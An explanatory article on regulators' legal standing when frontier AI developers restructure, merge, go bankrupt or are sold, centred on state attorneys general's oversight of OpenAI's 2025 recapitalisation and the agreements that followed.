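# Public regulator standing in the restructuring or sale of AI developers

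## What standing means and what can change hands

Standing is the legal right to be heard by a court or agency. When a company restructures or sells itself, the people with money at stake usually have standing. A public authority has it only where a statute, an agreement or a judge grants it, and what the authority may do with it varies widely by area of law.

Regulators' standing in a company's restructuring or sale usually concerns only specialists, but it matters more widely when the company is a frontier developer, one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several frontier developers have promised to test their models, secure them and limit their release, and have made some of those promises to governments. A merger, a bankruptcy or a change in share rights can put the models under the control of people who never made those promises. The legal route the deal takes largely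 determines whether any public body must be notified of the change or may object to it.

### From notice to approval

The weakest right is *notice after the fact*. Registered American arms manufacturers and exporters, for example, must generally report a merger, acquisition or divestiture they take part in within five days of closing, according to the State Department in the Federal Register (2024). The burden is small, at an estimated two hours per filing, but the rule gives officials little power. They learn who now holds the business and can enforce existing law against the new owner, but only after the deal has closed.

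*Advance notice* also gives officials time to act while the parties can still change course. The same rules require at least 60 days' notice if the buyer of a registered arms company is foreign. During that time officials can ask questions, press for different terms or use any other power they hold, but advance notice alone does not let them compel answers.

*Access to information* is the power to demand documents, for instance on who stands behind a buyer or what the buyer plans for the safety staff. US merger review combines this power with advance notice of most deals above $133.9 million, according to Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With “acqui-hiring” In The Tech Sector*. An authority without this power can know less than the bidders. State attorneys general complained of this in the bankruptcy of the chatbot company Character.AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI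 Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*.

The *right to be heard* lets an authority file papers, present evidence and speak before the decision. The Bankruptcy Code gives this right to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The SEC may raise any issue in a reorganisation case, but it may not appeal. The U.S. Code's *Right to be heard*, which governs railroad bankruptcies, sets the same rule for the federal rail board, the Department of Transportation and the state commissions that regulate the railroad.

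Under a *right to object and appeal*, by contrast, the court must resolve an authority's formal objection, and the authority can appeal to a higher court if it loses. Much of the right's value probably comes from the delay this can cause, since a buyer whose financing is about to expire may prefer to concede a condition. Congress treated this right as separate from the right to speak. The notes to the SEC provision describe a compromise between the two chambers, under which the SEC may speak on everything but is not a "party in interest", the Code's term for those with a full seat in the case.

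*Prior approval* means a deal cannot proceed until the authority consents, whereas under any of the weaker rights it goes ahead unless someone persuades a court to stop it. For example, the U.S. Code's *Inalienability of licenses* forbids any transfer of a nuclear licence unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, "after securing full information", finds the transfer lawful and consents in writing. The ban covers involuntary and indirect transfers and transfers of control, so on its face it applies in a bankruptcy or a sale of the parent company.

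Authorities do not always hold these rights in order. One may have the right to speak in a case but no right to see documents, or may learn of a hearing too late to prepare. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding test for such arrangements. It defines control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt it while that still helps. The ability to warn, audit or publish a report is not enough. The paper is about the training and use of AI systems, but the test also applies to sales. A right of prior approval passes if the authority has the information to use it well, and a right of appeal passes only if the appeal succeeds before the deal closes.

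### How a developer changes hands

A *recapitalisation*, such as OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, changes a company's classes of ownership and who holds them, without a sale of the business. The staff and computers stay where they are, but control can move. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of stock at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. One class gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and another lets an independent trust choose most of the board. Neither carries economic rights. Amending terms like these could change who directs a company without anyone buying it.

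In a *merger*, two companies become one, or a buyer acquires the target's shares and runs it as a subsidiary. The target's contracts, debts and legal duties generally remain in force. A legally binding safety obligation therefore has a fair chance of surviving, though a new parent can change voluntary policies.

In an *asset sale*, the buyer purchases selected assets and leaves the company behind, with most of its debts and duties. Obhan and Chimni (2026), in *The company is not the capability*, warn that an AI buyer who acquires only the company, the code or the intellectual property may not gain the ability to develop and run the system.

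In a *licence-and-hire deal*, a larger company pays to license a smaller one's technology and hires its key staff. The smaller company stays legally independent, but Mondaq describes what remains as effectively a shell. In 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a coding start-up, and hired its chief executive. CNA's *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says* reports that Google DeepMind agreed in May 2026 to take more than 20 researchers from Contextual AI for between $80 million and $90 million, and that such deals do not require US antitrust review.

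A *public share offering* brings in outside owners. Anthropic sent a draft registration statement to the SEC in June 2026 and could go public only after the SEC had finished its review. The review covers what investors are told and does not assess who is fit to hold a powerful model. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each and, together with a private placement, raised about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The new shares did not bring control, because all holders of that class together have 49.9% of the general votes, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. At a company with a simpler share structure, the existing owners could lose control in the same process.

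Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law lets a company reorganise or sell itself under court supervision. The existing managers normally stay in charge, with nearly all the powers of a court-appointed trustee, though the U.S. Code exempts them from the trustee's duty to investigate. The company formally exits the reorganisation through a *chapter 11 plan*, which sets out who gets what. Creditors vote on the plan, the court confirms it, and lenders may become the new owners.

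A *section 363 sale* transfers a bankrupt company's assets before a plan, or without one. With the judge's approval, the buyer can take them "free and clear" of liens and claims. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) notes that these sales move faster than sales outside bankruptcy. They can also split a business. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that Character.AI plans to sell its app to one buyer and a technology licence to another, subject to court approval.

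### What moves, and what can get lost

An AI developer's central asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run or alter the model. The developer also has staff, training data, records of users' conversations and contracts for computing power.

A developer may not be free to pass all of this on. It may own some of its training data and software and use the rest under licence. Bankruptcy law usually lets a company transfer a contract even where the contract forbids it, but Morgan Lewis notes that courts have made an exception for non-exclusive licences of intellectual property. Courts disagree on whether a bankrupt company can even keep such a licence without the owner's consent. The federal appeals courts for the Third and Ninth Circuits, which cover Delaware and California, have ruled that it cannot, even if it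 has no plan to transfer the licence. Many AI companies would file in one of those two states. A buyer might therefore get the weights but not the right to use some of the data or tools that made them useful.

User data comes with the promises in the company's privacy policy, which a buyer may or may not take on. Computing contracts are as much a burden as an asset. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. Staff cannot be sold, but they can leave, and much of a developer's value can leave with them. David Wong argues that merger law should count such people among the assets a buyer acquires, according to a summary in National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust*.

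Some of a developer's safeguards have no price in the sale and can disappear during it. One is the safety framework, the developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these policies share capability thresholds (such as the ability to help with biological weapons), tests for whether a model is near them, and tighter security and release measures when it is. Where no law requires the framework, a new owner can rewrite it. Release controls are even easier to lose. For example, a new owner could quickly reverse a decision to offer a model only through the company's own servers, where the company can monitor use and cut off users.

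Promises to governments vary in strength. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including one to protect unreleased weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average for weight security was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Because the scoring counted only public evidence, a zero may reflect secrecy more than neglect. More importantly, the White House set up no mechanism to monitor the commitments, and breaking them carried no penalty. Inflection AI, one of the first signatories, later made a licence-and-hire deal with Microsoft. Microsoft had also signed, so the deal may have made little difference to the commitments, but a buyer that had not signed would have owed the White House nothing.

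Anthropic's 2026 commitments to the US Commerce Department have more force. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, they include government access to frontier models before release and rapid sharing of information on ways to bypass the safeguards. The department kept the right to reimpose controls if Anthropic fails to comply. But the arrangement is between Anthropic and the department, so a company that bought only the weights would not have made these commitments.

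### Why weights are not like a factory

A model's weights are a file, so a seller can deliver a copy and keep one, or license the same model to several companies, each of which can copy it again. A contract can require the seller to delete what it kept, but it is hard to prove that a deletion was complete. A court that unwinds the sale faces the same difficulty with the buyer. By contrast, the seller of a factory no longer has it after the sale, and a court that later finds the sale unlawful can more or less restore the earlier situation by ordering the buyer to give the factory back.

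Publication is the extreme case. Just Security observed in 2026 that nobody can withdraw a model once its developer has released the weights openly, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025. Anyone who holds the weights can also cheaply remove the safeguards trained into the model, according to research reviewed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

This bears on the scale of rights. Notice five days after closing is tolerable for a factory, because a later order can still repair most of the damage. For model weights, notice needs to come before the first copy leaves the seller's servers, because that copy cannot be recalled. A stray copy does lose value as newer models appear, and it is worth less to a small buyer than to a large one, because a frontier model needs a great deal of hardware to run and skilled people to improve.

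### Who speaks by default

In an ordinary sale outside bankruptcy, the directors negotiate, the shareholders may vote, and the buyer protects its own interests. In a chapter 11 bankruptcy, the U.S. Code lists the parties that may be heard on any issue: the company, any trustee, the creditors and the shareholders, and the committees and trustees that represent them. The list is open-ended, but it names only those who are owed money by the company, have invested in it, represent those creditors or investors, or manage the estate.

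The interests of buyers, shareholders and creditors can overlap with the public's. A buyer that means to run a model for years has reason to care whether it is safe, and shareholders dislike scandals. The overlap is smallest when a company is short of cash, because creditors then want the highest price soon, and restricting how the buyer may use the model's weights lowers the price.

Some developers have tried to use their own governance rules to make directors consider more than shareholders' interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose, and its directors must weigh the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. Those people cannot sue if the directors weigh their interests badly, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake bring that suit. The trust that chooses most of Anthropic's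 board is a further safeguard, but thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it.

That leaves third parties, who may never have used the product but whom a badly handled model could harm. Liability law protects them only as far as the developer can pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) takes $20 billion as about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Trout found that the largest technology groups could pay that much but smaller developers may not be able to, and that existing policies leave the economy largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk and so has an interest in the finding, but it rests on standard exclusions, such as those for warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure.

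People whom the model has already injured can file claims and appear in a bankruptcy as creditors, but those it might injure two years after the sale have no claims to file and probably do not know about the sale. A similar problem arose long ago with charities, which have no shareholders and often cannot name the people they exist to help. Under charity law, the attorney general, the chief legal officer of each US state, represents those people.

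## How attorneys general supervise a charity that restructures

In most states, only the attorney general has standing to intervene when a charity's directors misuse its funds or make deals that enrich themselves, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (2021).

A draft restatement of charity law, excerpted in The ALI Adviser, traces the attorney general's power to supervise charities to the English Crown's role as *parens patriae*, protector of subjects who could not defend themselves. The King's law officers exercised that role in court, and American attorneys general inherited it.

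Supervision by an attorney general does not make a charity state property. As the legal scholar Brody points out, a charity serves the group that its founders and funders chose, which is often much narrower than the general public. An attorney general enforces that purpose and cannot replace it with a better one. OpenAI's founders chose an unusually wide purpose, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, including through its safe development. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state took this purpose literally and concluded that its attorney general represents "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case. The attorney general, who has no general authority over AI safety, thus gained some through the wording of the company's charter.

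### California's notice and consent rules

California has put much of this power into statute. Section 12598 of the California Government Code (2024), part of the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act (usually called the Supervision Act), gives the attorney general primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets. Section 12591 bars any court from modifying or ending a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party to the case. According to California's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*, the attorney general can interview directors and subpoena records, and can ask a court to forbid a transaction, remove directors or dissolve the charity. An investigation takes anywhere from six months to a few years.

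Separate rules in the California Corporations Code require charities to report large transactions in advance. They apply to what California calls a "public benefit corporation", which is a nonprofit charity, not the for-profit form of the same name that Anthropic uses. Section 5913 covers asset sales, section 6010 covers mergers and section 5813.5 covers conversion into a business. Sections 5914 to 5926 set stricter rules for charities that run hospitals and other health facilities.

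| What the charity plans | What the attorney general receives | Period | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispose of all or substantially all its assets | Written notice | 20 days before the deal | 5913 |
| Merge with another charity | Copy of the merger agreement | 20 days before closing | 6010 |
| Merge with a business | Copy of the agreement, and a right of prior consent | 20 days before closing; no deadline for consent | 6010 |
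| Become a business corporation while it holds assets | Right of prior approval | No deadline | 5813.5 |
| Transfer a material part of a health facility's assets or control | Written notice, and a right of prior consent | 90 days to decide, plus 45 in some cases | 5914–5926 |

The California Code of Regulations' *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General* defines "substantially all" in the asset-sale rule as 75% of the charity's assets by either book or market value. The attorney general treats linked deals as one, so a charity cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a sale into small pieces. A notice that lacks the required information does not count as filed.

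Even so, a notice under section 5913 does not stop a sale. If the attorney general objects to the terms, the office has 20 days to negotiate or go to court. For a health facility, the charity may not sign the agreement until the attorney general consents. Before deciding, the office must hold a public meeting in the facility's county. It can hire experts at the charity's expense, and it considers the effect on local health care as well as the price. It can also attach conditions and have a court enforce them. California has no similar rules for AI developers, although a 2025 bill, AB 501, sought to restrict their conversions.

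OpenAI's incorporation in Delaware posed a further difficulty. The health-facility rules expressly cover nonprofits from other states, but section 5913 does not, and the California Attorney General describes the notice rules as applying to charities formed in California. According to the guide, an out-of-state nonprofit "may be subject" to California corporate law, particularly if it has little contact with its home state and vital California interests are at stake. The Supervision Act gave California a stronger legal basis for oversight because it covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold charitable assets in California.

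### Delaware's common-law power

Delaware has fewer written rules. The Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in Delaware* found no defined requirement to notify the attorney general when a charity sells its assets. The attorney general's authority over charities comes mainly from court decisions. *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc* (Wright, 2026) describes it as a long-standing common-law responsibility and cites a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision.

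The Marks case illustrates the routine work. The founder and only director of a small foundation had died, and his widow asked the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to backdate her election as director to cover about $80,000 of donations made while the foundation had no directors. She notified the attorney general, whose office joined the case, accepted her appointment and objected to the earlier date. Wright, the magistrate, recommended that the court deny the petition.

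Delaware's attorney general can also ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a corporation that misuses its powers, under the Delaware Code's *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings* (2023). This remedy is drastic, and a court seems very unlikely to use it against OpenAI over a disputed share structure.

When OpenAI decided to restructure, neither California nor Delaware had a statute that plainly required it to get permission. Both states' attorneys general could investigate and sue, which would at least delay the restructuring.

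### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns for investors, controlled by the nonprofit's board. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him after most of the staff threatened to quit. The consumer group Public Citizen then wrote repeatedly to both attorneys general, arguing that OpenAI no longer behaved like a nonprofit, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company*.

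In September 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI would move control of its core business from the nonprofit to a for-profit public benefit corporation. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, responded by opening a review on 9 October. Her office hired independent counsel and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company.

If the nonprofit gave up control, it was entitled to a fair price, but there was no obvious way to set one. Public Citizen's co-president valued control at $30 billion or more. One precedent was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and, according to The Markup, gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

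California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was investigating too. On 6 December 2024, his office told OpenAI in a letter that its articles of incorporation irrevocably dedicated its assets to charity. The office also asked how OpenAI planned to transfer those assets and what they were worth.

Other parties, which could not impose anything on OpenAI themselves, pressed Bonta to act. Meta, a competitor, urged him in December to stop the conversion. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned him to block the restructuring, have OpenAI's charitable assets valued and transfer them to independent charities. The same month the open letter *Not For Private Gain*, whose signatories included former OpenAI employees, asked both attorneys general to intervene.

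On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control after all. The for-profit subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would appoint its directors and hold a large stake.

### What changed OpenAI's mind

The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI's lawyers gave Bonta a softer account on 15 May in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), writing that the board had decided after serious deliberation, consultation with civic leaders and engagement with both attorneys general. Neither account mentions a threat to sue, and the officials' influence is difficult to separate from that of the public campaign.

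The lawyers said more about pressure from investors. They explained that AI development had become far more expensive and that OpenAI's unusual structure had put off many investors. Those who did invest had made their money conditional on near-term changes to the structure. This probably explains much of the attorneys general's leverage. OpenAI needed to restructure soon, so a lawsuit could have hurt it badly even if the states eventually lost.

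OpenAI's lawyers also denied that the nonprofit was contemplating a "conversion" or giving up control. Their denial was accurate for the plan of 5 May, but the petition they were answering predated that plan. In their letter, they dated the board's decision to keep the nonprofit in control to "this month".

More importantly, OpenAI argued that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its financial interests in the for-profit subsidiary. It said the nonprofit had transferred other assets to the subsidiary in 2019, in exchange for a stake that an independent valuation found fair. If this is right, charity law may apply to the model weights only indirectly, through the nonprofit's control of the company that holds them. If the subsidiary sold the weights, that might not count as a sale by the charity.

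The lawyers also reserved their objections to California's authority. In a footnote, they listed several disputed points, including the scope of Bonta's powers, the choice between California and Delaware law, and the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of a company's home state governs how its directors run it. They wrote that these questions were "not profitably addressed" while both sides were cooperating. They also rejected the comparison with the health-care conversions of the 1990s, because the cases the petitioners cited rested on the special statute for health facilities.

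They had a point about that statute, but Bonta's general powers over charitable assets do not depend on it. If the talks had failed, California might have spent months arguing about jurisdiction before a court considered the restructuring itself. Delaware did not have this problem, so it mattered that the two offices worked together.

### From the new plan to non-objection

Jennings spent the next months on the revised plan. She wanted the safety mission to take priority over profit, and the nonprofit to keep control and be treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. Bonta also used his contact with the company to discuss issues beyond the restructuring. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that he discussed children's safety with Altman in September 2025, after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a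 teenager to suicide.

OpenAI gave formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October. California Attorney General Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October, 17 days after the first notice. That is less than the 20 days an ordinary California charity must allow, but according to Bonta, his office had already been investigating for about a year and a half.

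In the memorandum, Bonta agreed not to object if the information from OpenAI was complete, its business did not change materially, and the nonprofit's board approved the deal. Bonta also relied on OpenAI's representation that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit. The preamble describes California's supervision as extending to out-of-state nonprofits such as OpenAI. OpenAI signed the document, so the states got their agreement without a court ruling on jurisdiction.

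Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, in return for commitments on safety and nonprofit control. Such a statement is weaker than the consent a California hospital needs, because it means only that the attorney general will not oppose the restructuring. The difference was probably small for OpenAI, since investors would have been reluctant to rely on a new structure that two states were trying to undo.

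The process worked better than the formal rules might suggest. OpenAI had planned to remove the nonprofit's control, but the attorneys general secured it before the deal closed. This required two willing offices, at least one of which brought in outside experts, and a company that wanted to finish quickly.

State officials also have their own interests. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's promise to remain in California among the concessions, alongside safety and the proper use of charitable assets. The promise is good for California's economy, but its benefit to the rest of humanity is unclear.

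### Why private lawsuits are a weak substitute

If an attorney general decides not to act, few others can. Even donors generally cannot act once they have given money outright. The Delaware court applied this rule in *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), and Wright quoted it in 2026. The institute accepted the attorney general's authority to supervise it but disputed a private plaintiff's right to sue.

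A private person can ask the attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name, as a relator. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, applied for this status in California. Bonta's office turned him down, as OpenAI noted in its May letter.

Musk had already sued OpenAI in his own name in August 2024. To get around the usual rule that donors lack standing, he argued that he had donated $38 million on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI replied that he had no standing because he had donated through an intermediary.

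In January 2026 US District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that defence and sent the charitable-trust claim to trial, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). She found the evidence about the conditions unclear, but reasoned that OpenAI's position would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. The ruling helps donors who attached conditions to their gifts, but not people who never donated, including nearly everyone OpenAI's mission is supposed to benefit.

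The trial lasted three weeks and centered on whether Musk had sued in time. Claims for breach of charitable trust have a three-year limit, so he had to show a breach that he had discovered, or that had become complete, after August 2021. He pointed to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit in 2019.

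On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust.

Musk's lawyer said after the verdict that he planned to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

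Even apart from the deadline, Musk was an awkward representative of the public. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and a setback for OpenAI would have helped xAI. The verdict came more than six months after the attorneys general had cleared the recapitalisation, so if Musk had won, the court would have had to consider unwinding a structure already in place.

The lawsuit's one advantage over the states' reviews was publicity. California keeps its charity investigations confidential unless they lead to a formal enforcement action. Musk's case revealed private notes from 2017 in which OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman worried that professing commitment to the nonprofit would prove to be a lie.

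### Developers outside charity law

These supervisory powers apply only when a charity is involved. Section 12581 of the California Government Code applies the Supervision Act to organisations that hold property for charitable purposes and to those that raise funds for them. Anthropic is a for-profit company, despite its stated public purpose. xAI was also for-profit in 2025, when OpenAI described it as a public benefit corporation without a charitable mission. An attorney general may still have consumer-protection or antitrust grounds to challenge such a company's sale, but cannot represent a charity's beneficiaries in doing so.

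An attorney general may not be able to sue a company just because a charity owns some of its shares. In a 1980 case, New York's highest court held that the state's attorney general could not sue a company for breach of its duties and unpaid dividends merely because a charity had received some of its shares as a gift. The court limited its decision to the facts of the case, and it does not bind California or Delaware. OpenAI's nonprofit is also in a much stronger position than an ordinary shareholder, because it appoints the company's board.

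Future AI developers are unlikely to start as charities, so attorneys general will probably not have the same chance to supervise them. OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit when they thought donations could pay for the research. By 2018 its board had concluded that donations would not be enough, and training a frontier model has become far more expensive since then.

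## What the OpenAI agreements give the states, and how they have held

The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Most of the memorandum's 28 numbered paragraphs describe how OpenAI will govern itself after the recapitalisation, and only a few give the state rights over what happens next. OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that runs the business, is not a separate party, so the state must mostly exercise its rights through the Foundation.

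### Twenty-one days' notice

Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

- a change of control of the for-profit company;
- a change to the mission in the company's charter;
- a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint the company's directors, or materially reduces the rights of its special "Class N" shares;
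- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California.

This is only one day more than an ordinary California charity must allow before it sells its assets, but the Foundation must give notice that far ahead of its consent to a deal, rather than ahead of the deal itself. For some deals, including most mergers, the company needs that consent before it can sign a final agreement, so the state should hear of a takeover while the parties can still change the terms.

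Paragraph 20 requires the Foundation's notice to include all the material facts. As under California's ordinary notice rules, the notice does not count as filed until it is complete. The attorney general can ask for more information and must receive it promptly. He can also hire outside experts and charge the Foundation their reasonable costs. The memorandum does not specify who decides whether a notice is complete. Presumably the attorney general decides first, and OpenAI can take any disagreement to the San Francisco Superior Court, which has jurisdiction over disputes under paragraph 24.

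Three weeks is still very little time to assess the sale of a frontier developer. Both states spent more than a year on the 2025 recapitalisation.

Between deals, the state relies mainly on meetings. Under paragraph 18, senior people from the company must be available every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI must help set the agenda and provide "timely information" about its operations and its progress towards the mission. The company must also publish a progress report at least once a year.

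Two further duties concern the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can order the company to reduce a risk or stop a model's release. Under paragraph 11, the Foundation must tell the attorney general about material changes to the committee's authority in advance, with no set number of days. The committee's right to approve the company's safety decisions comes from a separate contract between the Foundation and the company. The state receives that contract and any material amendments "promptly", which could mean after they take effect.

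### Time to sue, but no veto

The memorandum does not let the attorney general refuse a deal. Paragraph 20 mentions the cost of "making the determination", a phrase that would fit the hospital rules, under which the office does decide whether to allow a deal. But the memorandum does not specify what the attorney general would determine or what would follow if he disapproved.

An attorney general who disliked a deal would have to persuade OpenAI to change it or go to court, ideally before the 21 days ran out. The memorandum leaves the attorney general free to sue, because the promise not to object in paragraph 22 covers only the 2025 recapitalisation and paragraph 28 reserves all the attorney general's rights. The best argument would probably be that, under charity law, the Foundation's directors would breach their duties to its mission and public beneficiaries by consenting to the deal. This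 would be much harder than withholding approval, because the state would need to convince a judge quickly that the directors were disloyal or careless, not just that they had made a poor choice.

The promise in paragraph 22 also depends on OpenAI having given the state every material fact. If OpenAI left one out, the attorney general could argue that the promise no longer binds him. He might then challenge the recapitalisation, although a court would be reluctant to undo a structure into which investors have since put many billions of dollars.

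The memorandum has no expiry date, and under paragraph 27 it ends only if both sides agree in writing. But a future attorney general could release OpenAI from its promises without a public hearing. If the Foundation fails to give a required notice, the memorandum sets no penalty and does not void the deal.

### Deals the notice clause may miss

Under paragraph 7, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to sell material assets. Paragraph 19 requires advance notice to the state of certain decisions, including three weeks' notice of a headquarters move to Nevada, but it does not list sales of material assets. The Foundation could therefore apparently approve a sale of the model weights without telling the state beforehand. California could argue that a sale of nearly everything the company owns amounts to a "change of control", a term the memorandum does not define. That argument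 is weaker for a sale of the weights alone, since the same people would still direct the company afterwards.

A licence of the weights fits the wording even less well. If OpenAI gave another company a copy under a non-exclusive licence, OpenAI would still own everything it owned before, so the deal might not count as a sale. The Safety and Security Committee could have grounds to step in, because handing over the weights is arguably both a security decision and a release. But the committee would decide whether to do so, and the state might not hear of the licence until the next quarterly meeting.

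Neither paragraph mentions bankruptcy. A chapter 11 filing would not by itself change who controls the company, but control could pass later through a reorganisation plan or a section 363 sale. The judge's approval would then matter most. The notice duty depends on the Foundation's consent, so a deal that could go ahead without that consent would not trigger it. The memorandum would not impose the duty on a buyer either, because it applies only to its parties.

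The Foundation's own powers could also lapse. It keeps control of the company, and its approval rights under paragraph 7, only while it holds the Class N shares. These are separate from its ordinary shares, which were worth about 26% of the company at the recapitalisation. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could therefore sell its whole financial stake and still control the board. It could also keep its financial stake and give up the Class N shares, a decision paragraph 2 leaves to the Foundation's board. The state would have a good case that this was a change of control and required notice, but the Foundation would then have little left to consent to, and the notice duty would lose most of its value.

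The table sets the Foundation's approval rights beside the state's right to notice.

| Event at the for-profit company | Does the Foundation have to approve? | Does California get 21 days' notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover or other change of control | In most forms, yes | Yes |
| Sale of material assets, such as the weights | Yes | Not by name |
| Non-exclusive licence of the weights | Unclear; the safety committee may be able to block it | Not by name |
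| Chapter 11 filing | Not by name | Not by name |
| Public share offering | If the new shares can vote on directors | Only if it changes control or Class N rights |
| Charter amendment that weakens the Class N shares | Yes | Yes |

The approval column also depends on the company's charter and contracts, to which paragraph 7 refers for the details.

### Delaware's commitments

Delaware obtained much the same terms. Its Statement of No Objection has counterparts to the quarterly and semiannual meetings, the 21-day notice and the paid experts. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by campaigners behind the open letter of April 2025, lists 20 concessions and matches the paragraphs in Delaware's document to those in California's.

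In its summary, the Delaware Department of Justice describes the notice duty more broadly, as covering "significant changes in corporate governance". A broad reading of that phrase could include changes outside California's four, such as a new committee structure. It still does not obviously cover a sale or licence of the weights, because a company can sell or license its technology without changing how it governs itself.

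Both states secured the Foundation's sole power to appoint the company's directors, but its power to remove them is not exclusive. Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter also lets shareholders with two-thirds of the votes dismiss directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation would choose the replacements, so shareholders could not install their own candidates this way, but the threat of dismissal could discourage a director from putting the mission ahead of the share price.

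### The first year

CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (October 2025) reported that experts and advocates thought the for-profit company could end up making the decisions despite the Foundation's formal control. Their concern was reasonable, because every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, was also a director of the company. Most of the people who would decide whether to consent to a sale, and so whether to notify the states, would also be directors of the company being sold.

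The agreements gave OpenAI a year to slightly reduce the overlap between the two boards. In July 2026 it instead increased the overlap by adding two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board alone. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published about a year after the deal, these changes left nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on both boards.

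According to the review, OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. There is a small doubt about whether it met even the minimum. Delaware required two directors who do not serve on the company's board, and Kolter and Christiano clearly satisfy that. But California's paragraph 14 calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means in office when the parties signed, an existing director should have left the company's board, and a new appointment would not be enough. Even the critics accept Christiano's appointment as compliance, though, and he is probably a better safeguard than a long-serving director who gave up one of two seats.

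The evidence that the safety committee has acted is better. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a review from September, cites Kolter's testimony at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that the company had not pushed back. He did not name the models or say what worried the committee, but his testimony does suggest that the Foundation has some real power over releases.

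The same review found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people to run its grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the company they oversee makes safety decisions every day.

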